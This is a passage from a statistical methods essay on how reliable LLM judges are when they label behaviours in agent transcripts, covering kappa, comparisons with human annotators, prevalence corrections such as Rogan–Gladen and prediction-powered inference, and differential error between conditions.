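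A difference in how often the raters flagged violations can explain it. Working backwards from the published averages, expected agreement was about 68% between students and 74% between the judge and a student. Those values would arise if each student flagged about 20% of moves and the judge flagged about 10%. For 1,000 moves, that would give:

| | Two students | A student and the judge |
|---|---|---|
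| First student's flags | 200 | 200 |
| Other rater's flags | 200 | 100 |
| Flags in common | 117 | 66 |
| Agreement | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.35 |

In this reconstruction, a second student finds 59% of the violations that the first found, while the judge finds only 33%. The judge offsets these misses in percent agreement by raising fewer flags that the student rejects. The published figures do not determine these rates exactly, but the judge flagged 9.7% of moves in the full collection, close to the assumed 10%. Researchers who claim that a judge matches human agreement should therefore also report how often each rater used the label.

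### Comparing a judge with a majority vote

Researchers often compare a judge with the majority vote of several people. *The Collaboration Tax* did this with four experts and 100 conversations between pairs of agents. One label recorded whether the agents' claims were grounded, meaning they came from information one of the agents had stated. The experts agreed with each other at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.398, but the judge agreed with their majority vote at a kappa of 0.707.

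A majority vote cancels some of the experts' individual mistakes, as the paper notes, so an expert would also agree better with a majority than with another expert. The result therefore does not show that the judge was almost twice as reliable as an expert. A fair comparison would be between the judge and a fifth expert who is as good as the other four.

The last column below estimates that expert's kappa with the majority, assuming that the experts are equally good and make mistakes independently, that each feature appears in half the conversations, and that a coin toss settles ties. Under these assumptions, each expert would be right about grounding 82% of the time and the majority 91%.

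| Label | Between experts | Judge and majority | Fifth expert and majority (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are grounded | 0.398 | 0.707 | 0.52 |
| An agent asks its partner for specific facts | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.76 |
| The agents combine their information | 0.694 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| The receiving agent reworks the answer | 0.567 | 0.508 | 0.69 |

In the first two columns, the judge seems better than an expert on three of the four labels, but against a fifth expert it is ahead only on grounding. The estimates are rough, and if the experts shared some of their mistakes, their majority would be less accurate than the calculation assumes. Even so, the usual comparison clearly favours the judge.

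*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three experts' ratings of 200 supportive conversations on 21 measures, such as whether the listener encouraged the speaker to say more. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating. Because averaging cancels some of the individual experts' errors, a fourth expert would reach about 0.68 with the average of three ratings, and probably a little less with their median. Gemini was therefore close to an expert but probably not quite as good. Its kappas tended to be higher on the measures where the experts agreed well (a correlation of 0.67), which suggests that some measures were difficult for everyone.

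A judge can also do badly on a label that humans apply reasonably well. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three annotators sorted 100 user messages to a chatbot into "collaborative" and "directive", with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.506. The classifier reached a kappa of only 0.269 with their majority and 0.25 to 0.30 with each annotator. A fourth annotator would probably have reached about 0.63 with the majority, so the label's difficulty does not explain the classifier's low score.

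Reviewing only the disagreements also favours the judge, because it can only raise agreement. In the human check for *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), reviewing 13 disagreements raised kappa from 0.713 to 0.936, and all ten changes favoured the classifier. The paper rightly does not treat 0.936 as an estimate of reliability.

### Could the judge replace an annotator?

A simple way to avoid the majority-vote problem is to compare the judge with each human separately. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) did this for 54 models that checked answers against a known correct answer. Three experts labelled the same 1,994 items, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its average kappa with the experts is within one standard deviation of the human average, and "super-consistent" if it is more than one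 standard deviation above it. They found 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent ones.

The boundary between those two groups means little because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of humans, and the four super-consistent judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the human average. The comparison shows that humans can agree at about 0.80 when the task is clear and a correct answer is available. On a task like that, neither ambiguity nor human disagreement would explain a judge's kappa of 0.40.

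Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator each agree with the others. The judge passes if it does at least as well as the omitted annotator in at least half of these comparisons, with a small allowance because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace humans, depending on the model and the prompt.

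That test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each one, and replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if the replacement does not meaningfully lower agreement among the labels. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-world cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

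Both tests become easier to pass as the humans' agreement falls. Suppose three people have an average pairwise kappa of 0.80, and a judge that labels at random replaces one of them. The average drops to 0.27. If the average starts at 0.17, it drops only to 0.06. A researcher who tolerated a drop of 0.15 would reject the random judge in the first case but accept it in the second. Any allowance should therefore be small compared with the humans' own agreement.

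### When judges agree with each other

Some researchers skip human annotators and check whether several language models agree. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows why this can mislead. The study used judges to decide whether later astronomy papers had answered an AI-generated research question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or left it unaddressed. A non-expert, a professional annotation team and five models labelled 90 questions.

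The human annotators' kappa with one another was only 0.17. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had only 0.21 with the professionals and 0.02 with the non-expert. Estimating reliability from the models' agreement alone would therefore have given a figure more than three times the human one.

If all the mistakes were unrelated, these numbers would imply that the two models had correlations of about 0.77 with the truth and the professionals only about 0.27, though the formula is only approximate with four labels. The models could be right and the professionals wrong, but more plausibly the models make some of the same mistakes. Agreement alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

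Mao's other checks suggest how models could share mistakes. When Mao replaced the labels' names with neutral codes but kept their definitions, the kappa between GPT-4.1's old and new labels was only 0.57. The judge was evidently responding to the names as well as the definitions, and other models might respond to them in similar ways. Running GPT-4.1 again with an unchanged prompt gave kappas of 0.91 and 0.95 with its first run, so a rerun would repeat most of its mistakes.

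Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, had an even higher kappa of 0.71 with each other. Both almost never used the label "answered", and Mao suspects that they shared a cautious default. But a shared default alone cannot produce a high kappa, so the models seem more likely to have agreed on a simpler distinction than the codebook required.

Mao also finds that every model agreed with the professionals (kappas of 0.17 to 0.26) at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. This result depends on the choice of human, since every model scored 0.10 or lower with the non-expert. GPT-4.1's kappa averaged 0.18 across both humans, roughly matching the human–human kappa, but the other four models averaged between 0.07 and 0.12. With 90 items, the human–human kappa itself could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.32.

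Mao concludes that the humans' low agreement limits how well anyone can validate a judge, and blames the labels more than the judge. If mistakes were unrelated, a judge's average kappa with these humans could reach about 0.41, not 0.17, so the judges still had a lot of room to improve. But Mao seems right about the labels, since careful readers given ordered decision rules and worked examples agreed on fewer than half of the items.

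A test with known answers can reveal mistakes that raters share. Mao gave GPT-4.1 each question again, but with papers retrieved for a different question. The model had originally labelled 74% of the questions as having received some attention from later research. With the wrong papers, the share fell to 20%. The judge was clearly using the evidence, but it still found connections where there should have been almost none.

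LLM judges do not always agree with each other more than human annotators do. When Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues reran their privacy audit on 37 skills, GPT-OSS-120B flagged 7.26% of data moves and GPT-5 flagged 2.66%. The two models' verdicts on whether each skill contained any violation had a kappa of about 0.36. The human check of GPT-OSS-120B therefore gives little assurance about GPT-5's verdicts.

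### When more than one label is defensible

Some transcripts don't have one correct label, although the argument so far has assumed that they all do. In the negotiation study, for example, careful readers could disagree about whether a vague statement was firm enough for the partner to plan around. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025).

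Suppose that 40 of 100 transcripts have a clear label, half of them "yes" and half "no", and that both labels are reasonable for the other 60. Two careful annotators agree on all the clear transcripts. They have to choose one label for each of the others, and their choices match half the time. They therefore agree on 70 transcripts and have a kappa of 0.40, although neither has made a mistake. We would wrongly conclude from the attenuation argument that each had mislabelled about 18 transcripts.

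Two judges could also get every clear case right but differ when both labels are reasonable, with one always answering "yes" and the other always "no". Each would have a kappa of 0.40 with each human, the same as the humans have with each other. The first judge would apply the label to 80% of the transcripts and the second to 20%, and their kappa with each other would be only 0.12. The humans' labels give no reason to prefer either judge, even though the choice determines how common the behaviour appears.

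Guerdan and colleagues compare forced-choice labels, where the rater picks one option, with response sets, where the rater picks every reasonable option. Unlike forced choices, response sets would show that all four raters in the example fully agree, including about which 60 transcripts are open to interpretation.

With response sets, a rater who is unsure may select both labels to avoid deciding. Researchers can ask for a short reason whenever a rater selects more than one. If the reasons reveal a gap in the codebook, they can add a rule and have the items labelled again. If thoughtful people still disagree, it is more honest to report a range than a single figure. In the example, between 20% and 80% of transcripts show the behaviour, depending on how one reads the unclear cases.

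### What "as good as another human" is worth

If an LLM judge agrees with several humans as well as they agree with each other, on the same items and with similar label frequencies, researchers have a good reason to use it in place of one annotator. But when humans agree with each other at a kappa of 0.40, few researchers would want to rely on one person's labels, and most would have several people label each transcript and use the majority label.

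Researchers cannot get the same benefit by running one judge several times. In the balanced example from earlier, one human is right 82% of the time, and the majority of four humans whose mistakes are unrelated is right 91% of the time. If a judge is also right 82% of the time but nearly always repeats its own labels, the majority of four runs would still be right only about 82% of the time. Using different models would help only as far as their mistakes differ, and Mao's results suggest that models may share many mistakes.

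If ten people divide a large collection of transcripts between them, some will apply the label too readily and others too cautiously, so their errors partly cancel. A single LLM judge applies the same threshold to every transcript. If it treats every hedge as a concession, labelling more transcripts will not correct the error.

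## What a kappa near 0.40 implies about single labels and prevalence

The cautious judge and the liberal judge compared earlier both had a kappa of 0.40, although the cautious one missed most cases and the liberal one raised many false flags. Anyone who quotes a flagged transcript, or reports how common a behaviour is, needs to know which kind of judge produced the labels. They can work this out from kappa together with how often each rater applied the label, but not from kappa alone.

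### Opposite mistakes in the negotiation study

The negotiation study contains real examples of both kinds. The counts below are reconstructed from the rates and kappas in Yao and colleagues' paper, which does not include the counts.

| | Gemini: coordination withdrawal | Opus: voluntary project disclosure | Opus: misalignment recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Both marked the round | 7 | 19 | 5 |
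| Only the judge did | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Only the human did | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither did | 22 | 10 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | 7/17 (41%) | 19/20 (95%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| Specificity | 22/23 (96%) | 10/20 (50%) | 23/34 (68%) |
| Flags the human confirmed | 7/8 (88%) | 19/29 (66%) | 5/16 (31%) |

Gemini, judging coordination withdrawal, and Opus, judging project disclosure, each disagreed with the human on 11 rounds. Gemini had ten misses and one false flag, while Opus had one miss and ten false flags. Even with samples this small, the difference is hard to attribute to chance. If we treat the rounds as independent, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 22% to 64% for Gemini and 76% to 99% for Opus. The interval for specificity is 79% to 99% for Gemini and 30% to 70% for Opus.

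Gemini's misses did not affect the final dataset, which takes all three of these labels from Opus.

### What a single flag is worth

The chance that a flagged item really shows the behaviour is called the positive predictive value. It equals θs/p, where θ is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and p the judge-label prevalence. Studies often leave out sensitivity, but rearranging the formula for kappa gives the same quantity from the figures they usually do report:

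predictive value = θ + (κ/2) × (1 − 2θ + θ/p)

For misalignment recovery, θ is 0.15, p is 0.40 and kappa is 0.30, which gives 0.31, or 5 in 16.

The formula also gives the full range for the share of flags that are right when we don't know how often the judge flags transcripts. With a prevalence of 10% and a kappa of 0.40, that share ranges from 32%, if the judge flags 31% of transcripts, to 100%, if it flags 2.7%.

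If a researcher picked one of Opus's recovery flags at random as an example of agents repairing a misunderstanding, the example would probably be wrong. The human confirmed 31% of the 16 flags, and with so few flags the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. A flag still roughly doubles the chance that a round contains a recovery, from 15% across the subset to 31%. Opus was more reliable when it left a round unflagged, and the human agreed with 23 of those 24 labels.

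Gemini's labels for coordination withdrawal have the opposite weakness. Its flags were nearly always right, but the human annotator found withdrawal in 10 of the 32 rounds that Gemini did not flag, so a missing flag is only weak evidence that a round contained no withdrawal.

A flag from a judge with a kappa near 0.40 is a reason to read the transcript, but isn't enough to establish that the behaviour occurred. This matters most when someone acts on a single label, such as by quoting the transcript as evidence, discarding a benchmark run or accusing a model of deception. The citations that Dubois and colleagues recommend make a flag easier to check.

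Researchers can also combine repeated scans in a way that reduces the kind of error they most want to avoid. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes two methods. Counting a violation when either scan flags it catches more cases, and giving more weight to agreement between the scans reduces false positives. Neither method helps if the judge cannot detect the behaviour at all. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could barely distinguish transcripts with tool failures from those without, measured against the human labels.

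The predictive value from one collection may not hold in another. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, one judge checked three datasets for violations such as breaches of confidentiality. It found at least 96% of the violations in each, but 47% of its flags were right on the Registrar dataset, compared with 67% on the medical one and 90% on the Enron one.

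The judge's flags were most reliable on the Enron items, even though violations were rarest there and lower prevalence usually makes flags less reliable. The published counts imply that about 10% of the Enron items, 21% of the Registrar items and 25% of the medical items contained violations. The difference in reliability came from specificity. The judge wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless Enron items, compared with 29% of the harmless Registrar items and 17% of the harmless medical ones. The study attributes the higher rates in the two synthetic datasets to the judge treating ordinary professional work as violations.

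### When the false flags are not false

These calculations assume the human is right, but sometimes the human is wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, one judge checked whether agents had changed files when the user had only asked questions. Kappa was 0.44. With the ten cases weighted for how the researchers had chosen them, 55% of the judge's flags matched the human's, and the judge missed nothing the human had flagged. All three disagreements involved an agent that had edited only comments, Markdown or a context document, and the researchers concluded that the human had misread the rubric.

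*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found a different kind of mismatch in judges that check answers against source documents. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated a false claim the researchers had planted, but the judges could flag any error. Humans reviewed 25 apparent false positives and found that 22 were correct detections of some other error, two were mistakes in the labels and one was unclear.

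Some of Opus's 11 unconfirmed recovery flags may have been real recoveries that the annotator overlooked. Rereading those 11 rounds would be a quick way to find out, provided somebody also rereads a few rounds on which Opus and the annotator agreed. Without that check, taking 31% as the best available figure seems more reasonable than assuming the annotator was wrong.

### Why counting flags misstates prevalence

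Labelling more transcripts does not correct a judge's tendency to over-flag. It only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

With c for specificity, as before, the judge-label prevalence is

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

Here is what the judges in the reconstructed tables would report at three levels of true prevalence, if their error rates stayed the same:

| True prevalence | Rate reported with Gemini's errors on withdrawal | Rate reported with Opus's errors on disclosure |
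|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 54.5% |
| 30% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 22.8% | 72.5% |

For a behaviour that occurs in 30% of rounds, one judge would report 15% and the other 64%, although their kappas are 0.40 and 0.45. Both judges also understate how much prevalence varies. When the true rate rises by 40 percentage points, their reported rates rise by only 15 and 18 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the raw rate is too high and when it is too low. False positives and false negatives cancel only if prevalence is exactly

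(1 − c) / [(1 − c) + (1 − s)]

A judge overstates prevalence when the true rate is below its break-even point and understates it when the true rate is above. That point is about 7% for Gemini on withdrawal and 91% for Opus on disclosure, so Gemini would understate almost any realistic rate of withdrawal and Opus would overstate almost any realistic rate of disclosure.

Yao and colleagues mostly describe their percentages accurately, as the prevalence of judge labels. But in one place they treat a percentage as the rate of the behaviour itself. They write that when both agents could see each other's projects from the start, agents "still voluntarily disclose project information in over half of rounds", based on a figure of 61.3%. With a specificity of 50%, the judge would have flagged half of the rounds even if no agent had disclosed anything, so its labels alone are not enough to support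 the claim.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) is about judges that review customer-transaction agents and miss many of their defects. It argues that evaluators should use a measured miss rate to correct the reported figure, not just present it alongside that figure. That seems right in principle, but with a kappa near 0.40, the correction can be less reliable than the figure it corrects.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

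The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests. It takes two steps:

1. Collect the terms in the equation above that contain θ. Since Youden's J is s + c − 1, this gives p = (1 − c) + Jθ. The judge flags a share 1 − c of items even if none shows the behaviour, and each extra point of prevalence adds J points.
2. Solve for the prevalence: θ = (p + c − 1) / J.

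Opus flagged project disclosure in 55.7% of all 2,880 rounds. Its specificity in the subset was 0.50 and its J was 0.45, so the corrected prevalence is (0.557 − 0.50) / 0.45, or about 13%.

The correction lowers the estimate from 56% to 13%, but the 13% is very uncertain. It would be 21% if Opus had wrongly flagged one round fewer in the subset, and 2% if it had wrongly flagged one more. The uncertainty in specificity alone (95% interval 30% to 70%) allows any prevalence from 0% to about 40%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and in the large sample, runs from 0% to about 51% for these counts. Even that interval treats the 40 rounds as independent, although they came from only ten games.

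The corrected estimate is unstable because the correction divides by J. An error in the estimated specificity grows by a factor of roughly 1/J, which is more than two for Opus on disclosure, and the variance of the estimate grows with 1/J². Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. In Fiedler's data, J was as low as 0.09 when Mistral Large graded one model's answers to biology questions. The interval around that J included zero, where the correction is undefined. When J is low, Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate rather than switching to a different formula.

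The correction works much better with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, and uses GPT-5.4 to label 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85. J was 0.84, so correcting the rate magnified errors only slightly. The correction still depends on the assumption that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates when both points come from human reviewers, because the 164 pairs included none of that kind.

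### When the corrected prevalence is impossible

For misalignment recovery, the correction gives an impossible answer. Opus flagged 23.8% of all rounds, its false positive rate in the subset was 11/34, or 32.4%, and its J was 0.51:

(0.238 − 0.324) / 0.51 = −0.17

A prevalence of minus 17% means that the inputs are inconsistent. A judge with these error rates would flag 32% of rounds if none contained a recovery and 83% if all of them did, so it could not flag only 24% at any true prevalence. Recoveries being rarer in the full collection than in the subset therefore cannot fully explain the low flag rate.

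Several explanations remain. Sampling luck alone could account for the result, because a specificity of 76% would raise the corrected value to zero, and 76% is within the interval for specificity (51% to 81%). The subset may also have contained unusually confusing rounds, which led Opus to make more false positives there. Or the human may have missed some recoveries, which would make Opus's specificity look worse than it was.

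The ten games seem to have been unusual. Opus flagged recovery in 40% of the subset but 24% of all rounds, and disclosure in 72.5% against 55.7%. Gemini flagged misaligned mental models in 37.5% against 21.4%, and domain specialization in 7.5% against 25.8%. In the full collection, Gemini found specialization mainly in rounds where the agents reached the best joint outcome, so the subset may have contained a smaller share of such rounds. With only ten games, these differences could still be due to chance. Yao and colleagues say only that the rounds were held out and drawn from ten games, so readers cannot tell whether the selection was random.

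Researchers usually set a negative estimate to zero, as the study of AI reviewers does when the judge-label prevalence falls below the 3.2% that false positives alone would produce. This is harmless when the judge is good and the behaviour may well be absent. Reporting 0% for recovery would be misleading, because the human found six repaired misunderstandings in 40 rounds. It is better to report that the correction failed and look for the reason. The 13% estimate for disclosure is a possible value, but it is equally suspect because it relies on the same subset and assumptions.

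### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach begins with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. In its basic form, the estimate is

human rate in the subset + (judge rate in the collection − judge rate in the subset)

If the judge flags a smaller share of the full collection than of the subset, the subset probably contained more of the behaviour than usual, which would make the human rate too high. For project disclosure, adjusting the human rate by the difference between the judge's two rates gives 50 + (55.7 − 72.5), or 33%.

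The basic form gives the judge's labels too much weight, because it assumes that a 17-point difference in the judge's rate reflects a 17-point difference in the behaviour. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ. For a present-or-absent label and a large collection, the best λ is the human's marking rate among items the judge flagged minus the rate among items it did not flag. For disclosure, the human marked 19 of the 29 flagged rounds and 1 of the 11 others, so λ is 19/29 − 1/11, or about 0.56. This shrinks the adjustment and gives an estimate of 41%. If the judge's labels carried no information, λ would be zero and the estimate would be the human rate.

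The table shows the results of applying the Rogan–Gladen correction and PPI++ to every label in the final dataset, using counts reconstructed in the same way. All figures are percentages.

| Label | Judge rate, all rounds | Human rate, 40 rounds | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 21.4 | 40.0 | 9 | 31 |
| Agreement abandonment | 17.1 | 20.0 | 12 | 17 |
| Coordination withdrawal | 32.6 | 42.5 | 22 | 32 |
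| Domain specialization | 25.8 | 10.0 | 49 | 21 |
| Misalignment recovery | 23.8 | 15.0 | −17 | 11 |
| Voluntary project disclosure | 55.7 | 50.0 | 13 | 41 |
| Fairness appeal | 17.4 | 20.0 | 7 | 14 |
| Threatening language | 2.4 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 2 |

With a large random subset, the last two columns would nearly agree, because both methods estimate the same quantity. Here they differ by a factor of two or more for most labels. The PPI++ figures look more plausible, partly because the method keeps them close to what the human found in 40 rounds. If those rounds were not a random sample, any resulting bias carries over to the PPI++ figures.

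PPI requires the human-labelled items to be a random sample of the collection, or a sample with known selection probabilities that researchers can correct for by weighting. It works whatever mistakes the judge makes. Rogan–Gladen works even if the labelled subset has a different prevalence from the collection, as it will if researchers deliberately included many positive items, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both.

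### How many human labels a judge can save

The benefit of PPI depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and the human's. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that in a very large collection, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by about the square of that correlation. If the correlation is ρ, then n human labels are worth

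n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Kappa equals the correlation when both raters use the label equally often, so a kappa of 0.40 means a ρ² of 0.16. Two hundred randomly sampled human labels plus an unlimited supply of judge labels are then worth 200 / 0.84, or about 238 human labels. The judge saves the work of labelling 38 transcripts.

The same paper shows that, when the goal is to estimate how common something is, no asymptotically unbiased estimator based on the same human and judge labels can exceed this limit in large samples. The gain is smaller if the collection is not much larger than the subset.

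Arawjo used simulations to turn the same relationship into a rule of thumb. A judge becomes worthwhile when ρ² reaches 0.4 (a kappa of about 0.6), where each human label is worth roughly one and a half. Below a ρ² of 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43), Arawjo considers the judge "not worth the trouble". This is a better basis for a cut-off than the adjectives in the published scales because it reflects how the labels will be used. It applies only to estimates of this kind, though, and a judge that falls below the cut-off may still be useful for finding transcripts to read.

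The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels much less efficiently. In a large collection with a random subset labelled by humans, its variance is (1/ρ² − 1) times the variance of counting the human labels, which follows from Lee and colleagues' variance formula. At a correlation of 0.4 the factor is 5.25, so the correction with 200 human labels would be only as precise as counting about 38. Its variance is lower than that of counting only if the correlation is above about 0.71.

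Suppose a behaviour has a prevalence of 30% and a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.72. The judge's kappa is 0.40, and it flags 41% of items. The table gives the approximate typical error, in percentage points, with 40 or 200 randomly chosen human labels. The error is the bias for the raw rate and the standard error for the other methods.

| Method | 40 human labels | 200 human labels |
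|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| Human labels alone | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Basic PPI | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| PPI++ | 6.6 | 3.0 |

With 40 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than no correction. Basic PPI is worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ is only slightly better than ignoring it. Someone with a random sample and a judge this weak therefore loses almost nothing by reporting just the rate from the human labels and its confidence interval.

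Researchers have found ways to get more out of weak judges, but all these methods need more information than a yes or no for each item. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the probabilities that a language model assigns to each label and shows that this can change how much the model adds to the human labels. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's confidence. With 500 human labels, it raised the effective sample size by between 30% and more than 300%, depending on the quantity being estimated. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) looks for the kinds of item on which the model and people tend to agree. On comparisons of chatbot answers, where the two agreed only weakly, this clearly reduced the error, while PPI++ brought only a marginal improvement. These gains may not carry over to behaviours like the ones in the negotiation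 study.

### Tests of the corrections

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction and tested it in simulations and on real data. In the simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It labelled 1,000 items, and another 200 had human labels. They tried 21 values of the true rate, with 10,000 repetitions each. Confidence intervals around the raw judge rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

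Lee and colleagues took their real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same comparisons and estimated how often each of six models won. Across 100 random splits, with 10% of the comparisons used to measure the judge's errors, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

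They then asked whether it would have been better to use the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50%, the correction does better only when both are above about 85%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

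Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They simulated collections of 2,000 items with prevalences from 10% to 90%, judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8, and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also proved that, in large samples where the items for human labelling are chosen at random, even basic PPI has smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

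On Chatbot Arena, they used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. The judges were weak, with estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46, which makes this a close match for a kappa near 0.40 or below. Ten percent of the comparisons had human labels, and Chen and colleagues repeated the random split 1,000 times. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals for a win rate:

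| Method | Width of the interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and two equivalent methods | 27–30 |
| Basic PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

An interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about a win rate. The raw judge rate had narrow intervals, but for some combinations of judge and models they never contained the true value.

Chen and colleagues conclude that PPI++ is the better choice, which seems clearly right for a random subset. However, their comparison leaves out the simplest method, which is to count the 41 to 49 human labels in each split and ignore the judge. This would give an interval about 25 points wide, so even the best correction seems to have been no better than ignoring the judge on these data.

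Lee and colleagues mainly reply that human-labelled sets are often not random samples. The sets may be older than the items under study, or researchers may have filled them with difficult cases. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%. PPI and direct counting were biased whenever the two rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen remained accurate.

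That is an advantage, but the simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, and in real collections they may differ. The judge in the study of agents with memory wrongly flagged 29% of harmless items in one dataset and 1% in another, so using its specificity from one to correct the other would have given a badly wrong estimate. Sets filled with difficult cases are especially risky because the judge will make more mistakes on them. With a J near 0.40, the correction also has little advantage unless the human-labelled set is large.

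When a judge's kappa is near 0.40, labelling a new random sample by hand is usually the better way to find out how common a behaviour is. If people labelled one round from each of 200 randomly chosen negotiation games and found disclosure in 30% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 24% to 37%. That estimate would depend on how the annotators read the codebook, but not on Opus's labels.

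## Comparing judge labels between conditions

Many researchers want to know whether agents do something more often in one condition than in another, and don't need the exact rates. The common claim that a weak judge gives the direction of a difference but not its size is true if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both conditions. A kappa from a pooled validation subset can't establish that it does.

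### When the mistakes cancel

A judge's rate is p = (1 − c) + Jθ, where c is its specificity, J is Youden's J and θ is the true prevalence. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in groups A and B, the term 1 − c disappears when we subtract one rate from the other:

p(A) − p(B) = J × [θ(A) − θ(B)]

Fiedler gives the same result. With a J of 0.4, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 8 points. As long as J is above zero, the observed difference has the right sign on average, and two groups with the same prevalence get the same expected rate. Under this assumption the common claim is correct, and researchers who know J can recover the size of the true difference by dividing the observed difference by J.

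The smaller difference takes more data to detect. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 40% of transcripts in one group and 60% in the other. Researchers with error-free labels would need about 94 transcripts per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70, they would need about 610, or six and a half times as many. If the rates were 10% and 30% instead, they would need nearly ten times as many transcripts with this judge as with error-free labels.

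### When the error rates differ

Epidemiologists have long known that comparisons can fail when a test makes mistakes at different rates in the groups being compared, which they call differential error or differential misclassification. Here is an example in which the two groups behave identically:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
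| False-positive rate | 20% | 30% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all transcripts | 14% | 14% |
| False flags, as a share of all transcripts | 16% | 24% |
| Judge-label prevalence | 30% | 38% |

The observed difference is 8 points, which is what a true difference of 20 points would produce with a J of 0.4 and the same error rates in both groups. With 1,000 transcripts per group, chance would produce a gap this large well under once in a thousand tries, so a significance test would not reveal the problem. Kappa, which is 0.36 for the two groups together, would not reveal it either.

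The judge's false-positive rate could easily differ between conditions. One condition may produce longer transcripts, which give the judge more chances to flag something wrongly, or more polite hedging that the judge mislabels as agreement.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an exact formula for the distortion. A group's bias is its false positives minus its false negatives, as a share of all its items. The observed difference between two groups is the true difference plus the difference in their biases. In the example, the bias is 10 points in group A and 18 in group B, and this difference accounts for the whole 8-point gap.

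Differential error is a bigger problem with a weak judge because the real difference shrinks with J, while the spurious difference does not. Suppose a behaviour rises from 20% of transcripts in the first condition to 30% in the second, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.70 in both. If its false-positive rate falls from 30% to 24%, it will flag about 38% of transcripts in each condition, and the rise will disappear. If the false-positive rate falls further, the behaviour will seem to become rarer. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 5%, a fall in false positives could not hide the rise. Even if the judge made no false positives in the second condition, it would flag 28.5% of those transcripts, compared with 23% in the first.

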